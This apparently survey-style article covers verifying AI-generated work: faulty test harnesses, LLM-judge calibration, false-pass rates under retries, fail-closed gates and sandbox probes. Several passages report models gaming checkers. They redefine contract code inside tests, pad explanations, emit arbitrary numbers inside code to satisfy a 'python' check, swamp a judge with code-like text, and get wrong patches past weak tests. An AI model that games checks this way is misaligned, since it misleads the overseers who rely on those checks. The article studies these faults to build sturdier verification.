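They also tested a gate that blocked any program that failed at least one test. It blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs with the faulty harness, and in eight with the crashed tests repaired. When a single failure blocks a release, even a few false oracles can block many correct programs. The study could not measure how often the gate would let a wrong program through, because the builder never produced one.

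Like a solver timeout, a crashed test should count as inconclusive. Yin and colleagues found harness faults that can let incorrect solutions pass. They removed 35 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark because the program that reads its test output counted skipped tests as passes. In three SWE-bench tasks, a patch that changed nothing could pass because a report with no test results received full credit.

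### Observed effects instead of opinions

Some claims that seem to need judgement can be checked by experiment. *SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for reports of security faults in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money. Analysis tools produce many such reports, and many are wrong.

In one system, a model writes a test that should trigger the reported fault. The harness runs the test and compares a relevant value, such as the contract's recorded owner, before and after. If the value has changed, a model judges whether the change supports the report. A model can therefore block a confirmation, but it cannot confirm a report unless the value has changed. But the model also chooses which value to watch, so a poor choice could still let a harmless change count as confirmation.

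The table gives the precision, meaning the share of confirmations that were right, on two sets of known faults.

| Evidence required | SmartBugs-Vul | FORGE-Vul |
|---|---|---|
| The test ran without error | 120 of 137 (87.59%) | 369 of 395 (93.42%) |
| The value also changed, and the model agreed | 117 of 119 (98.32%) | 365 of 370 (98.65%) |

The system confirmed about 84% and 85% of the faults in the two sets, so it missed roughly one in seven.

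Chen and colleagues also repaired contracts but kept the old reports, which were now false. Tests still ran without error for 64 of 139 repaired contracts in one set and 57 of 100 in the other. The comparison and the model's check rejected all but one in each set. A test that runs without error is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless something also checks the test's effect.

Precision was lower, between 75% and 80%, on reports from six real analysis tools. Precision depends on what share of the claims being checked are true. Nearly all the reports in the two benchmark sets were true, while real tools raise many false alarms. Very short reports also led the model to misunderstand what it should test.

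Chen and colleagues found that the model sometimes redefined the contract's code inside its own test, so the test triggered a fault in the model's version and not in the original. Their harness removes such redefinitions before it runs anything. A pipeline that relies on observed effects has to check that they come from the original program.

### How well judges separate right from wrong

When no program can check an answer, the remaining option is a language-model judge. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a careful form of judging on multiple-choice questions. One model answers and defends its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model, the judge, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges its weakest claim, and the exchange can last up to 12 rounds. The useful signal is the judge's acceptance of an answer that the first model never revised.

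They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across many fields. In the table, "the rest" means all answers that the judge did not accept or that changed along the way.

| Questions | Answering model and judge | Accepted unrevised | Right among those | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
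| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA, a judge's acceptance was useful evidence that an answer was correct for two of the three pairs. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was almost no evidence for the middle pair, and when Haiku was the judge, the answers it accepted were right less often than the answers it did not accept. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. The strongest pair separated right answers from wrong ones, but 41% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Acceptance with that error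 rate can help a person decide what to check first, but it cannot support a certificate.

Sedoc and colleagues describe the collapse as a warning that operators can detect without knowing the right answers. That seems mistaken, because operators need those answers to calculate how often accepted answers are right. They have to test a judge on labelled examples from their own task to find out whether they are in the first situation or the last.

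A simpler method did at least as well on GPQA. When Sonnet 4.6 answered each question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. This takes more model calls, and the answers can agree because the model repeated a mistake. The methods caught different errors. When all eight answers agreed and a stricter version of the judge also accepted the answer, 96.3% were right, but only 54% of the questions met both conditions.

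Giving a judge better evidence can help more than prompting it to reason more. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tested judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on factual answers. Their verdicts were right 44% to 78% of the time when they relied on memory alone, and 68% to 88% when they also received retrieved documents. Larger judges would probably do better in both conditions.

#### Stated confidence

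A pipeline can accept the judge's verdict when the judge's confidence is high and pass other cases to a person. This works only if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that verdicts with a stated confidence of 90% are right about 90% of the time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) cites earlier research that found judges' stated confidence to be higher than their accuracy.

Newer models have the same problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-6 Luna had to pick the correct legal holding from a list or decline to choose. When the list contained no correct holding, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%. Ignoring every answer below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong picks, but finding a threshold that works requires labelled data. The model was answering questions rather than judging another model's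 work, but deciding that no option is good enough is much the same task.

A judge's confidence can be useless for detecting its errors on some kinds of work. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), every language-model judge tested performed close to chance on prose without a reference answer, yet was still confident. A system that refers only uncertain cases to a person would refer few of these. Operators also can't assume that a confidence correction fitted on one task works on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that the earlier studies of judge confidence it reviews had not tested this.

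Text that has nothing to do with quality can also change a judge's verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that this happened less often with stronger judges but still occurred.

#### Errors that the judge and the generator share

A judge that shares the error behind a model's answer will approve that answer. Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 write and judge answers within a single response. Under a rule that required at least one challenge, the gap in accuracy between accepted answers and the rest was 13.6 points, compared with 29.1 points when Haiku judged under a similar rule. Without the rule, Sonnet accepted its own answer every time.

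Sion and April found evidence against using a different model as the judge, although the preceding point seems to favour it. When GPT-5.5 wrote the new tests instead of Claude, they detected 85.1% of the planted faults, no more than the builder's own tests and about ten percentage points fewer than Claude's new tests.

The two findings are compatible. In the single-response version, the judge shared both the model and the whole conversation, so either may explain the smaller gap. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have written weaker tests. The evidence supports giving the judge a separate context, which is easy to do. It does not settle whether the judge should also come from another company, and a weaker judge from another company can be worse than a strong one from the same company.

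Asking one model several times adds less than it appears to, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives the example of Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is weak evidence that the model repeats its mistakes, because majority voting is not expected to help a judge that is wrong more than half the time, even if its errors are independent.

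### Choosing a checker

The choice should start from the requirement and not from whichever checker is already available:

1. Split the requirement into parts and give each part the strongest checker that can decide it. Use a proof where a formal specification is practical, and tests or another observed effect where the behaviour is visible when the program runs. Leave to a judge only what remains.
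2. Collect labelled candidates from the pipeline's own task. Include right solutions that look unusual, ordinary mistakes, and wrong solutions that someone built to slip through. The labels must not come from the checker under test.
3. Try the obvious cases in the real harness. A known right solution must pass, a candidate that does nothing must fail, and a skipped or crashed test must not count as a pass.
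4. Measure the false-pass and false-reject rates separately. Use some of the labelled candidates to adjust prompts and thresholds, and keep the others for the final measurement.
5. Record what each verdict rests on. Wu and colleagues propose five items: where the tests came from and who saw them, what behaviour they cover, where the expected results came from, what actually ran, and how anyone settled disputed cases.
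6. Measure again whenever the model, the prompt, the harness or the kind of task changes.

A judge's approval may certify a candidate only if all of these conditions hold:

- No program can decide the requirement.
- The judge's measured false-pass rate on this task is below a limit that the operators set beforehand.
- On labelled examples, the candidates it accepts are right clearly more often than the others.
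- It works in a separate context from the model that wrote the candidate and sees the evidence itself, not that model's summary.
- Nobody has trained or repeatedly revised candidates against its verdicts.
- Someone can find and undo a false pass before it does serious harm.

If any condition fails or is unchecked, the judge may only reject candidates or refer them to a person. A rejection cannot cause a false pass, but it can block good work, as many of the vetoes in Kaynar and colleagues' test did. Referral is therefore the better default when no program can confirm the judge's objection.

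For `Largest`, Dafny and the held-out tests determine whether the code is right. A language-model judge could compare the specification with the user's request and flag the missing `m in s` for the person who approves the specification to check. If the judge finds nothing wrong, that person still has to read the specification.

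## How often a pass is wrong, and why retries make it worse

The false-pass rate describes how a checker treats wrong candidates. A user who receives a pass needs a different number, the chance that the passed candidate is correct. That chance also depends on how often the model gets such tasks right. It takes three quantities to work out:

- p is the share of the model's candidates that are correct.
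- s is the chance that a correct candidate passes.
- f is the chance that a wrong candidate passes, which is the false-pass rate.

Out of all candidates, a share ps is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. Therefore

P(correct | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a checker passes 95% of correct candidates (s = 0.95) and 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02). If 20% of candidates are correct (p = 0.2), then out of every 1,000, 190 of the 200 correct ones pass, along with 16 of the 800 wrong ones, so 92% of passes are right. With the same checker on harder tasks where p = 0.01, 9.5 correct candidates and 19.8 wrong ones pass per 1,000, so only 32% of passes are right.

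The formula is easier to use with odds. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by s/f, which is 47.5 here. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 12 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 2.

The chance of an error also grows when a job has several parts that each need a pass. If each passed part is wrong with probability e, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of n parts is wrong as 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 8%, a program with ten methods that all passed has roughly a 55% chance of containing a wrong one.

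### Adding retries

If the harness tries a single task with a fixed p up to k times and stops at the first pass, the number of attempts doesn't change how far that pass can be trusted. With p = 0.2, for example, a pass on the fortieth attempt is as likely to be right as a pass on the first. Each attempt passes with probability a = ps + (1 − p)f, so the chance that the first pass comes on attempt j and is wrong is (1 − a)^(j−1) × (1 − p)f. Summing over all j gives (1 − p)f / a, which is also the chance that a pass is wrong when there is only one attempt.

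The harm comes from tasks that the model cannot solve. There every pass is false, and the chance of getting one within k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^k

For f = 0.02 and k = 50, this is 64%, so a checker that catches 98% of wrong candidates still passes at least one on nearly two-thirds of the impossible tasks.

Real workloads mix solvable and unsolvable tasks, and the operator usually can't tell them apart. Suppose the model can't solve 50 out of 100 tasks and has p = 0.2 on each of the others, with s and f as before.

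| Attempts allowed | Correct passes | False passes | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 5 | 31.6 | 7.5 | 81% |
| 10 | 41.5 | 12.6 | 77% |
| 20 | 45.7 | 20.5 | 69% |
| 50 | 46.1 | 35.7 | 56% |

Retries are useful at first. Going from one attempt to five adds 22 correct passes and fewer than six false ones. From the twelfth attempt on, a new pass is more likely to be wrong than right. Going from 20 attempts to 50 adds half a correct pass and 15 false ones, because the model has already solved nearly all the tasks it can.

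Real tasks vary this much in difficulty, although an even split between solvable and impossible ones is artificial. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Given the model's actual success rate on each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

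### When attempts are not independent

The formula for unsolvable tasks assumes that each wrong candidate has an independent 2% chance of passing. But a model may give much the same wrong answer every time, and a program such as Dafny will normally give the same result whenever it checks the same file. The table shows three ways f could average 2% over many unsolvable tasks.

| How the false passes are spread | False pass after 1 attempt | Within 50 attempts |
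|---|---|---|
| Every wrong candidate has a 2% chance of passing | 2% | 64% |
| In one task in ten, each wrong candidate has a 20% chance; in the rest, none | 2% | 10% |
| In one task in fifty, every wrong candidate passes; in the rest, none | 2% | 2% |

For a given average f, the first row is the worst case, as long as f doesn't rise from one attempt to the next. In a repair loop f may rise, because the model receives feedback on why each attempt failed, and its later attempts can shift towards errors the checker misses.

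The last row describes a weak specification. If the approved specification of `Largest` lacks `m in s`, every program that exploits the gap will pass, whichever attempt produces it. Retries add little to this problem, and repeating the check doesn't reduce it.

Repeating a check can help only if its errors vary from run to run. As with two kernels, the error rates multiply only if the errors are independent. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that repeated agreement by a learned judge does not show that the judge is sound.

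Iyengar's data on eight language-model judges include one case where repeating the check didn't help and one where it did. On mathematics questions from MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On science questions from GPQA, the same voting method cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

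If a judge's answers vary and the harness resubmits a rejected candidate until the judge approves it, each call gives the unchanged candidate another chance of approval, with probability f. The harness should store one result per candidate and return it when the same text comes back.

### What experiments on resampling found

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined the then-common hope that a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its code passed the tests. They used the HumanEval exercises, with the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to measure correctness. Resampling can't lower the chance that a passing solution is wrong, so if a strong model's first answer is right more often than a weak model's passing answers are, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate.

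Stroebl and colleagues also penalized false passes. A correct pass earned 1 point, a false pass lost c points, and the score was zero if nothing passed. With c = 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though computation carried no penalty. When c was high enough, the best limit was zero. The share of false passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for some models and gradually for others. They couldn't explain the difference.

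The same scoring applies to the 100 tasks above. Another attempt is worth making only if the chance that a new pass is correct exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the harness should stop after 11 attempts, and with c = 4, after three. With c = 8, it shouldn't start, because even a first-attempt pass is correct only 84% of the time, below the 89% required.

Later work with human checks supports the main result. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to get a response past an automatic checker, then had experts examine a sample of the passed responses. The experts judged 28% of the responses wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that reviewed the responses also found more errors in the groups that needed more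 attempts, but in every group they reported far fewer errors than the experts did.

Iyengar found that f depends heavily on which model writes the candidates. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they reported that weaker models produce more false passes. The two results are compatible because Iyengar measured f, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that were wrong, which also depends on p. If the strong model were right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, and every correct solution passed, then by the formula 97% of the strong model's passes would be correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's. The strong model would do better because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though a larger share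 of them pass.

### Training against a checker

A retry loop selects among the candidates a model already produces. Training with passes as the reward changes the model itself, so that it produces more of whatever passes. If some feature of a wrong answer makes it pass, training can make that feature more common and so raise f.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed this by adding known faults to a correct checker for arithmetic problems. One faulty checker also accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about the 50th training step, its false-pass rate had risen to nearly 1, and the model stopped improving. Another accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write out code with an arbitrary number as its result, and its true accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies,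 reports that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the correct checker. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that the initial error rate doesn't predict the outcome, since total collapse can follow even when that rate is very low.

#### *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*

This effect is normally hard to measure because nobody can compute the true quality of every output during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute it. The model reads about a decision by an access policy, a set of rules that allows or blocks an action, and has to state which facts caused the decision. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, with 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which minimal sets of features settle a decision. An explanation's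 true score rises when it cites features that matter and falls when it cites irrelevant ones.

They then built seven kinds of faulty checker and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps, while the exact checker scored every output in the background. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. The table shows that score afterwards on 96 cases from policies not used in training, with two values where there were two runs.

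| Checker used for training | Its fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the cited ones settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Counts the relevant features cited and ignores the rest | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random noise, 5% | Misreads each feature as cited or not cited 5% of the time | 0.821 |
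| Random noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model decides which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency checker, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when three settled the decision. In the first run, the checker's own score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. A checker with heavy random noise did about as much damage, but its own score was also low, which would have warned an operator. The outcome-only checker gave nearly every response full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

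Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had measured each checker's *selection error*, the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. It was 50.4% for the outcome-only checker, about chance, and 20.8% for the sufficiency checker. An outdated policy that lacked one important rule got 10% of all decisions wrong but had a selection error of only 4.2%, which fits the lack of harm in training. Checkers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low, given the same selection error and the same share of useful training steps.

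The direction of these results is better supported than their size. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency checker lowered the true score every time compared with exact training, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain why it was smaller. They tested only small models on one type of task, and the finding that the language-model judge did no harm comes from a single run.

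The model still padded its explanations when it was given real policies it had never seen, citing nearly every feature. It nevertheless had the highest overall score of the models compared, because citing many features raised the score on those policies. A single summary score can therefore hide the damage even on new data.

#### Random errors do less harm

Some evidence suggests that training can tolerate frequent verifier errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs on programming tasks with random errors added to the test results. With false passes and false rejects both at 5%, the best average score during training was 0.892, and with both at 30% it was still 0.869. With both at 50%, a pass gives no information about correctness, yet the best score was 0.781. Much of each score therefore can't have come from learning which programs were correct. Nearly all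 these results also come from one random seed.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sets of findings by distinguishing two kinds of error. A model can learn to trigger errors that depend on what it writes, but not random ones. Builders should assume that errors depend on what the model writes, since tests and judges tend to fail on particular inputs. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

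A measurement of f made before training no longer applies afterwards. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, recommends scoring outputs twice, once with the checker used in training and once with a panel of checkers that the model never trained against.

### Measuring the false-pass rate with planted faults

Operators can estimate f by planting candidates they know are wrong and counting how many pass. For `Largest`, these could include programs with faulty loops, a program that hides an `assume` statement, and a correct-looking program whose specification lacks `m in s`. Each must go through the whole pipeline, not just Dafny, because the harness can also cause a false pass.

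If none of n planted candidates passes, f could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of f at which a run of n rejections would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, the bound is 0.99% if no candidate passes and about 1.6% if one does. Both figures hold only if the 300 candidates are independent. If they are ten slight variations on each of 30 faults, the effective sample size may be closer to 30, for which the bound with no passes is 9.5%.

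The bound holds only for faults like those planted. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models write wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then checked whether the tests accepted any of them. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer, the tests for 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference solution. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same tests, the average was 57.8%, and over three runs 35 of the 49 tasks had at least one such patch accepted. These figures count tasks with a weakness, so they are not estimates of f, and some of the differences in behaviour may be harmless.

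Rajan's audit also shows why someone has to confirm that a planted candidate is wrong. When Sonnet 5.5 wrote patches without seeing part of the reference solution, 28 of the 91 that passed were the reference solution. Counting those as false passes would make the tests look worse than they are.

A good set of planted faults therefore draws on several sources. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its checker on reference solutions altered in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid. But during training, an agent got past an early version of the checker by filling its output with complicated code-like text that overwhelmed the language-model judge. Small changes to a reference solution probably wouldn't produce such text. Operators should add wrong candidates from the model itself, false passes found in earlier audits, and the strongest available model's attempts to get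 wrong outputs past the checker. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring f on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

### Setting limits on attempts and thresholds

An upper bound on f gives a limit on retries. If the operators want the chance of a false pass on an unsolvable task to stay below d, they need

k ≤ ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

which is roughly d/f when both are small. The table uses d = 5% and assumes that no planted fault passed.

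| Planted faults, none passed | Upper bound on f | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0% | 2 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 51 |

A pipeline that allows 50 attempts needs about ten times as much testing as one that allows five. The limit on attempts has to cover every attempt at the task, or a user can get around it by starting a new session or switching to another model.

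Operators may also want a minimum share t of passes to be correct. Rearranging the first formula gives

f ≤ ps(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t)

For t = 99% and s = 0.95, f must be at most 0.24% when p = 0.2, and about 0.01% when p = 0.01. Showing the second figure would take around 31,000 planted faults, so on tasks that hard, measuring a checker's error rate can't realistically support a claim of t = 99%. The operators need a proof, or a person who reviews each pass.

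If the checker returns a score, raising the acceptance threshold lowers both f and s, and it makes a pass more trustworthy only if s/f goes up. Iyengar looked for the threshold that produced the most correct patches when a language model scored an agent's work on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt, requiring a score of 0.5 cut the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct patches and there was no second try. The best choice was no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. That calculation treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch, so a pipeline that issues certificates should be stricter at any number of attempts.

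A final check outside the retry loop can make it safer to allow more retries. Suppose the 100 mixed tasks get up to 50 attempts each, and the harness then runs held-out tests once on each candidate that passed. If those tests accept every correct candidate and miss one in ten wrong ones, regardless of why the first checker passed them, false passes fall from 35.7 to 3.6 and the share of passes that are correct rises from 56% to 93%. The harness must not retry a task after its candidate fails the held-out tests, because false passes from those tests would then accumulate too.

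## Making every failure end without a certificate

The error rates in the previous section describe checks that ran. A harness can also record a pass when a check timed out, crashed or never started.

### The gate rule

The *gate* is the part of the harness that turns check results into a verdict. It may record a pass only if every required check ran, finished and returned success on the exact candidate on record. In pseudocode:

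```text
decide(job, results):
    if job.checks is empty, or any check has an empty list of items:
        return INCONCLUSIVE
    if the sandbox probe for this run did not succeed:
        return INCONCLUSIVE

    complete = true
    for check in job.checks:
        r = the result of this check
        if r is missing, unreadable or unfinished,
           or r.run != job.run, or r.checksum != job.checksum:
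            complete = false
        else if r.outcome == FAILURE:
            return REJECT
        else if r.outcome != SUCCESS or r.items != check.items:
            complete = false

    if complete: return PASS
    return INCONCLUSIVE
```

A run number and a checksum tie each result to one run, as they do for Dafny's messages, but here the checksum also covers the approved specification, the settings and the tool versions. Each check also has a list of items it must cover, such as the method `Largest` for Dafny or the names of twelve tests. These lists come from a file that the model cannot edit.

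Only one line of code returns a pass. The harness writes "inconclusive" into the record before the first check starts, and replaces it only with the value that `decide` returns. If the harness itself crashes before then, the record stays "inconclusive".

A proven failure counts even when another result is missing. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, apply the same rule in a gateway that allows an AI agent's proposed actions, denies them or sends them for review. The gateway treats a missing or malformed fact as unknown, never as a match, but still denies the action if there is a contradiction on any other fact.

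*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that adding a required check to a gate cannot raise its false-pass rate, even if the new check is a poor language-model judge. Let A be the wrong candidates that one check passes and B those that another passes. If the gate requires both checks, the only wrong candidates it passes are those in A ∩ B, which is never larger than A. By the same reasoning, adding a required check cannot lower the false-reject rate. If passing either check were enough, adding a check could not lower the false-pass rate or raise the false-reject rate, so the paper's software combines checks only by requiring all of them.

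### Eight cases that can become passes by accident

| Case | How it becomes a pass | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The harness looks for an error message and finds none | Inconclusive |
| Solver answers "unknown" | The harness takes "no counterexample found" for a proof | Inconclusive |
| Crash | The harness ignores the exit code and reads old or partial output | Inconclusive if the checker crashed; reject if the candidate crashed on a valid test input |
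| Unparseable output | The parser returns an empty list of errors | Inconclusive |
| Missing file | The harness skips the check that needs the file | Reject if the model had to supply the file; inconclusive if it is a trusted file |
| No tests collected | No tests ran, so none failed | Inconclusive |
| Empty theorem list | Every theorem on an empty list has a proof | Inconclusive |
| Sandbox not active | The checks run as usual, and no message reports the missing protection | Inconclusive, whatever the checks returned |

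The failures in the rows on tests and theorems both happen because any statement about "all" members of an empty collection is true. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this fault in checkers they had already released. In one task, a model had to repair a set of accounts, and the checker required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty file meets both conditions, so a model could pass by deleting the accounts. The repaired checker has a list of the original transactions and requires each one to be present.

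The checker itself can also produce the empty collection. Another of their checkers, which looked for invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a list of known law reports. A made-up citation to a report that wasn't on the list never matched, so the checker found no citations to examine and passed the document.

Tests can stop running even if nobody deletes them. Three of the researchers' test modules began by checking which of two sandbox programs was available. After a code change, the check for the second program would cause an error. The researchers' machines had the first program, so Python never ran the second check and the full test suite passed. On systems without the first program, the modules would have crashed before Python collected any of their tests. A harness that only counts failures could miss this, but one that compares the names of the tests that ran with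 a fixed list would catch it.

### When to reject and when to record no verdict

Every gate that fails closed withholds the pass in these cases, but designers disagree about when to call the result a reject and when to call it inconclusive. The label matters because the model normally tries again after a reject, while an inconclusive result may stop the run or go to a person.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a loop in which a model works on a task until an independent checker passes the result or the budget runs out. The checker returns pass, reject or *incapacity*, and it may return incapacity only if someone called it incorrectly or a trusted file is missing or unreadable. Suppose it cannot parse a JSON file. If the model wrote the file, the checker returns reject, and the model can fix the file. If the file holds the checker's reference data, another attempt cannot help, so the loop should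 stop. The two errors can look identical, but the harness can tell them apart because the task's author listed beforehand which files the model may not change.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach to rejection in *FinVerify*, which checks numerical claims that AI agents make about company finances. A language model extracts the figures, periods and units from the evidence, and ordinary code then runs up to five groups of checks. FinVerify accepts a claim only if every applicable group passes, and rejects it only if a check proves a violation. Otherwise it abstains, including when no check applies.

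| Situation | *Bounded Loops* | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate is empty or malformed | Reject, if the checker requires content | Abstain, unless a check proves a violation |
| Trusted data is missing | Incapacity | Abstain, or leave out the check that needs the data |
| A check finds a violation | Reject | Reject |
| A check finishes without an answer | Not covered | Abstain |

The last row is a gap for pipelines that use a solver. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that exactly one of their three verdicts always applies, but they assume that each check either settles its condition or hits one of the two permitted obstacles, which excludes a solver that returns "unknown".

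#### What each choice costs

The narrow incapacity rule lets the loop continue when work is empty or malformed. Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted it after finding that 24 of their checkers reported incapacity for such work, which ended the run even though the checker had the information the model needed for a repair. The mistake also distorted their measurements, because 84 of 233 planted test cases received no verdict and were excluded from the calculation. The false-pass rate among the rest looked perfect.

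Ending every failure without a certificate does not make a weak checker stronger. In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, repaired checkers passed none of 171 planted bad files and rejected none of 62 good ones, but the bad files had the same kinds of faults that had guided the repairs. The researchers then made new bad files that kept their structure but lost their content, such as a data-protection agreement with all its headings and no text under them. The same checkers passed 14 of these 60 files (23.3%).

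FinVerify's caution costs coverage. The table shows its results on five sets of claims.

| Set of claims | Claims | Wrong ones accepted | Correct ones rejected | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 357 | 21 | 65 | 67 |
| FinQA | 600 | 49 | 46 | 83 |
| TAT-QA | 600 | 43 | 13 | 39 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 67 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 1 | 17 | 4 |

On XBRLFiling, where the checks could use figures and formulas from official company filings, FinVerify almost always reached the right verdict. On Agent Finance Reasoning, FinVerify accepted only 69 of the 167 correct claims. A language-model judge accepted 155 of them, but it also accepted 120 wrong claims, while FinVerify accepted 21. FinVerify had some advantage in this comparison because the judge did not see the underlying filings.

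Of the 200 claims that FinVerify rejected on that set, 65 were correct, which is surprising for a system that rejects only proven violations. One likely reason is that the proofs start from what a language model extracted. If the model assigns a figure to the wrong year, the code can correctly prove a violation that isn't in the claim. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can affect later checks, but did not measure how often they do.

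FinVerify can also drop a check without abstaining. It selects which checks apply after reading the claim, and it checks against an official formula only if one is available. Nine XBRLFiling claims had no official formula, so the accounting check tested only whether the calculation was internally consistent, and FinVerify accepted five of them. A gate with a fixed list of required checks would have recorded all nine as inconclusive.

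For `Largest`, the two designs differ most when Dafny reports that it could not prove a postcondition. The code may be wrong, or it may only be missing an invariant. Inside the repair loop, the *Bounded Loops* approach works better, because the model can often fix either problem. After the last attempt, FinVerify's rule is better, because a user will read "reject" as "this code is wrong". The harness should then report a reject only if something has shown a fault, such as a test on which the code returned the wrong number. Choosing the wrong outcome here can confuse a user, but it cannot produce a pass.

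### A sandbox that may not be there

The last case in the table of accidental passes was a real risk for LeanEval while it used landrun, which could silently run without a sandbox. The maintainers therefore tested the protection directly.

Their probe is a small fake submission that tries to write files in five places:

- the system's temporary folder
- the user's home folder
- the folder above the project
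- a folder outside the project, through a link placed inside it
- the project's own build folder

Only the last of the five writes may succeed. It is essential to the test because if Lean never started, all five would fail, and a probe that checked only for blocked writes would report a working sandbox.

A second probe looks for leaked credentials. It places fake secrets in the parent process's environment, then checks which environment variables the submitted code can read. Three variables must be present, two more are allowed, and the probe fails if it finds any others. Because it checks against a list of permitted names, it also catches kinds of credentials that nobody anticipated.

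#### Pins and repeated probes

A probe's result applies only to the version of the software that ran, so the maintainers pin each outside program. They pin repository code to a single commit rather than a version tag, which is less safe because the program's owner can move it to different code. An automatic audit blocks any change to LeanEval's workflow files that contains an unpinned dependency.

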